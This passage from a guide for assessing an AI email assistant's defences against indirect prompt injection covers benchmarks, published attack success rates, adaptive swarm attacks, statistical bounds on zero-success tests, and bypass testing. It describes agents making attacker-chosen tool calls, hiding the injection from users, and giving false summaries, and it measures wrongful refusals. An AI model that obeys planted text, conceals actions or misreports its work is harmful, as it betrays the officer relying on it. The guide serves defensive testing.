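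Newer tests are harder. *StepGuard* (2026) describes AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer tasks whose plans change along the way, and in which some of the outside text contains instructions the agent should follow. This matches the officer's case, where a supplier may legitimately write "please use the new order number from now on". A control that made the assistant ignore every instruction in an email would do well on AgentDojo but badly on AgentDyn.

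IPI (indirect prompt injection) Arena, from the security company Gray Swan, grew out of a public attack competition. According to *AutoPI* (2026), it is the public version of a benchmark on which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI report results. A program checks whether the agent made the harmful tool call, and a language model usually judges whether the agent hid the injection and the harmful action from the user. The second criterion partly covers false summaries, which a check on tool calls misses.

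However, *AutoPI* notes that Anthropic and Google replay a fixed set of attacks from the competition, so a low score shows that a model resists attacks that people devised against other models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* attacked current models adaptively, using a group of AI agents that shared notes while searching for injections. The agents still succeeded against frontier models, and more capable attacking models worked together better. The paper adds that most research teams don't release their adaptive attackers, for fear of misuse, so nobody else can rerun them on a new model.

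Developers publish injection rates in the system cards that accompany their models. These are some of the figures from 2026:

| Model | Test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% for a single attempt, 78.6% by the 200th |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Graphical interface, added safeguards | 57.1% by the 200th attempt |
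| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5, June | Coding, adaptive attacks | 0.41% |
| GPT-6 Sol, October | Indirect injection | 2.87% |

VentureBeat reported the Opus 4.6 figures, and Digital Applied (2026) took the other two Claude figures from the Fable 5 card. The GPT-6 Sol rate comes from a robustness score of 97.13% against indirect injection, which Cross (2026) attributes to OpenAI in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. If the score is the share of attempts the model resisted, about one indirect injection in 35 succeeded. The same model scored 99.99% against direct injection.

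The rows can't be ranked because the companies used different attacks and settings. Opus 4.6 was perfect in one setting and failed most of the time in another, so a figure for coding may be a poor guide to how an assistant that reads email will perform.

Models are improving quickly on these tests. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer restrictions, had the lowest attack success yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models with their own system cards, including OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and the card for Claude Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. An assessor should look up the results for the exact model the unit will run, in the test setting closest to the unit's.

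Even the right figure describes only the model's behavior. It helps the unit estimate how often the assistant will attempt a harmful call, but the unit still has to measure what happens to that call.

### Running the test on the officer's assistant

The unit's whole-system test should use a copy of its own mailbox, files and database, with injections for each of the six goals in the earlier table. For each trial, the tester records whether the model made the attacker's call and whether the call took effect. If H is the share of trials in which the model makes the call, and L is the share of those calls that take effect, then for any goal that needs a tool call

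attack success rate = H × L

In the tests by Aljumaily and colleagues, the larger model made the attacker's call in 84% of episodes and the attack succeeded in 8%, so L was about 10%. With a model that made the call in only 1% of episodes, the same L would give a success rate of about 0.1%. Most of that improvement would come from the model, and it could disappear with the next update or a better attack.

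If the unit's chosen model resists nearly all planted text, H will be close to zero and the tester will learn almost nothing about L. The tester should then repeat the trials with a weaker model, or with one deliberately set up to follow planted text. The repeated trials also produce sequences of calls that the author of the enforcement script may not have thought of.

The false summary needs separate scoring because it involves no tool call. A person can compare the summary with the emails and the log of completed calls. A language model could do this faster, but it would also read the planted text and could be misled by it.

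The tester also needs two measures of how the controls affect legitimate work. The completion rate is the share of ordinary requests that the agent finishes correctly, measured with and without the controls. The wrongful refusal rate is the share of legitimate calls that a PEP blocks, which Zhu and Wang call over-defence. Both are necessary because an agent may get around a wrongful refusal and finish the task, or may fail for reasons unrelated to the rules. Uppala's proxy refused no authorized calls, yet Qwen completed fewer tasks with it than with the prompt alone.

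The requests should come from the officer's real work, including rare jobs such as the monthly report and awkward ones such as dealing with a port strike that delays every order.

### What zero successes can prove

Suppose the tester runs 300 injection trials and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

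(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The true rate could therefore be almost 1%. A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of trials.

| Trials with no success | 95% upper bound | Successes this would allow in 10,000 exposures |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 295 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 99 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

An exposure is one instance of the assistant reading an injection. 10,000 exposures is a lot for a single officer, but less for a department with thousands of assistants or an attacker who can send email automatically. The bound is also a worst case. If the true rate were 0.1%, 300 trials would produce no successes about 74% of the time, and 10,000 exposures would produce about ten.

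The same arithmetic applies to wrongful refusals. If a PEP wrongly refuses none of 140 legitimate calls, its true rate of wrongful refusal could still be about 2%. For an assistant that makes 300 legitimate calls a day, that would be six wrongful refusals daily.

Trials may be less independent than they look. A tester might get 300 trials by combining 10 injection texts with 30 tasks, but if the outcome depends mostly on the text, the effective sample size is close to 10 and the upper bound is about 26%. Repeated attempts can also be far from independent, as the Opus 4.6 results show. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, more than 90% of cases would have had at least one success by the 12th attempt. The actual figure was 78.6% after 200 attempts, presumably because attacks succeeded early in some scenarios and never in others. The assessor should therefore ask for results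 by injection text and by task as well as the total.

The bound also applies only to attacks like the ones in the test, and running more trials doesn't change that. An attacker who adapts doesn't pick texts at random from the tester's collection. The two prompting defences in the study by Nasr and colleagues could have passed a large fixed test with a bound near 1%, and an adaptive search would still have beaten them more than 95% of the time. Without an adaptive test, the official should assume that a determined attacker will eventually get the model to make any call it can make.

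This problem affects the enforcement test much less, because the test covers calls instead of texts. An attacker can word the planted email in endless ways, but every attack has to end in a call to one of six tools, with arguments that a rule can check.

### The evidence to ask for

An assessor doesn't need to repeat all of this work, but should ask for the following before recommending that the official authorize the assistant:

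1. **An inventory of routes.** It should cover the ways out that involve no tool call as well as the tools themselves, and name the PEP or the block on each route.
2. **The results of a bypass test.** Someone other than the developer should have tried each route around the gateway, with the credentials that are actually on the runtime's machine. "The network blocks it" is a design claim until someone has tried the connection.
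3. **The permitted set for each task.** This should give the allowed tools, the limits on their arguments and the most harmful call that remains. For the delivery updates, that is a false date for an open order. The official can then decide whether that call is an acceptable risk, which is a more manageable question than whether the assistant is secure.
4. **The refusal logs.** The number of refusals in the log should match the number of forbidden calls that the script sent, with the right rule beside each one. Logs from a trial period are useful too. If a month passes without a single refusal, a dummy call to `delete_record` can reveal whether the PEP is still refusing and logging calls.
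5. **The results of the whole-system test.** These should include the number of trials, the separate values of H and L, completion of honest tasks, wrongful refusals, and what the attackers knew about the controls. At least some of the attackers should have had the rules in front of them and time to revise their attempts.
6. **A plan for retesting.** Authorization should cover a particular combination of model, tools and policy, and the unit should repeat the tests that a change affects.

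| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new model or a reworded prompt | The whole-system test, and any check that uses a model as a judge |
| A new tool, or new code behind an old one | The inventory, the bypass test, the enforcement test for that tool, and the whole-system test for tasks that use it |
| A changed rule, tag scheme or directory | The permitted sets, the enforcement test and the honest tasks |
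| A newly published attack | The whole-system test with that attack, adapted to the unit's rules |

A provider may update a hosted model without changing its name, so the unit should request a fixed version or advance notice. The enforcement script takes minutes, so the unit can rerun it automatically after every policy change. Adaptive attacks take far more time and work, and the unit will probably have to ration them. It should run them first on tasks that combine outside text, restricted files and outgoing email.
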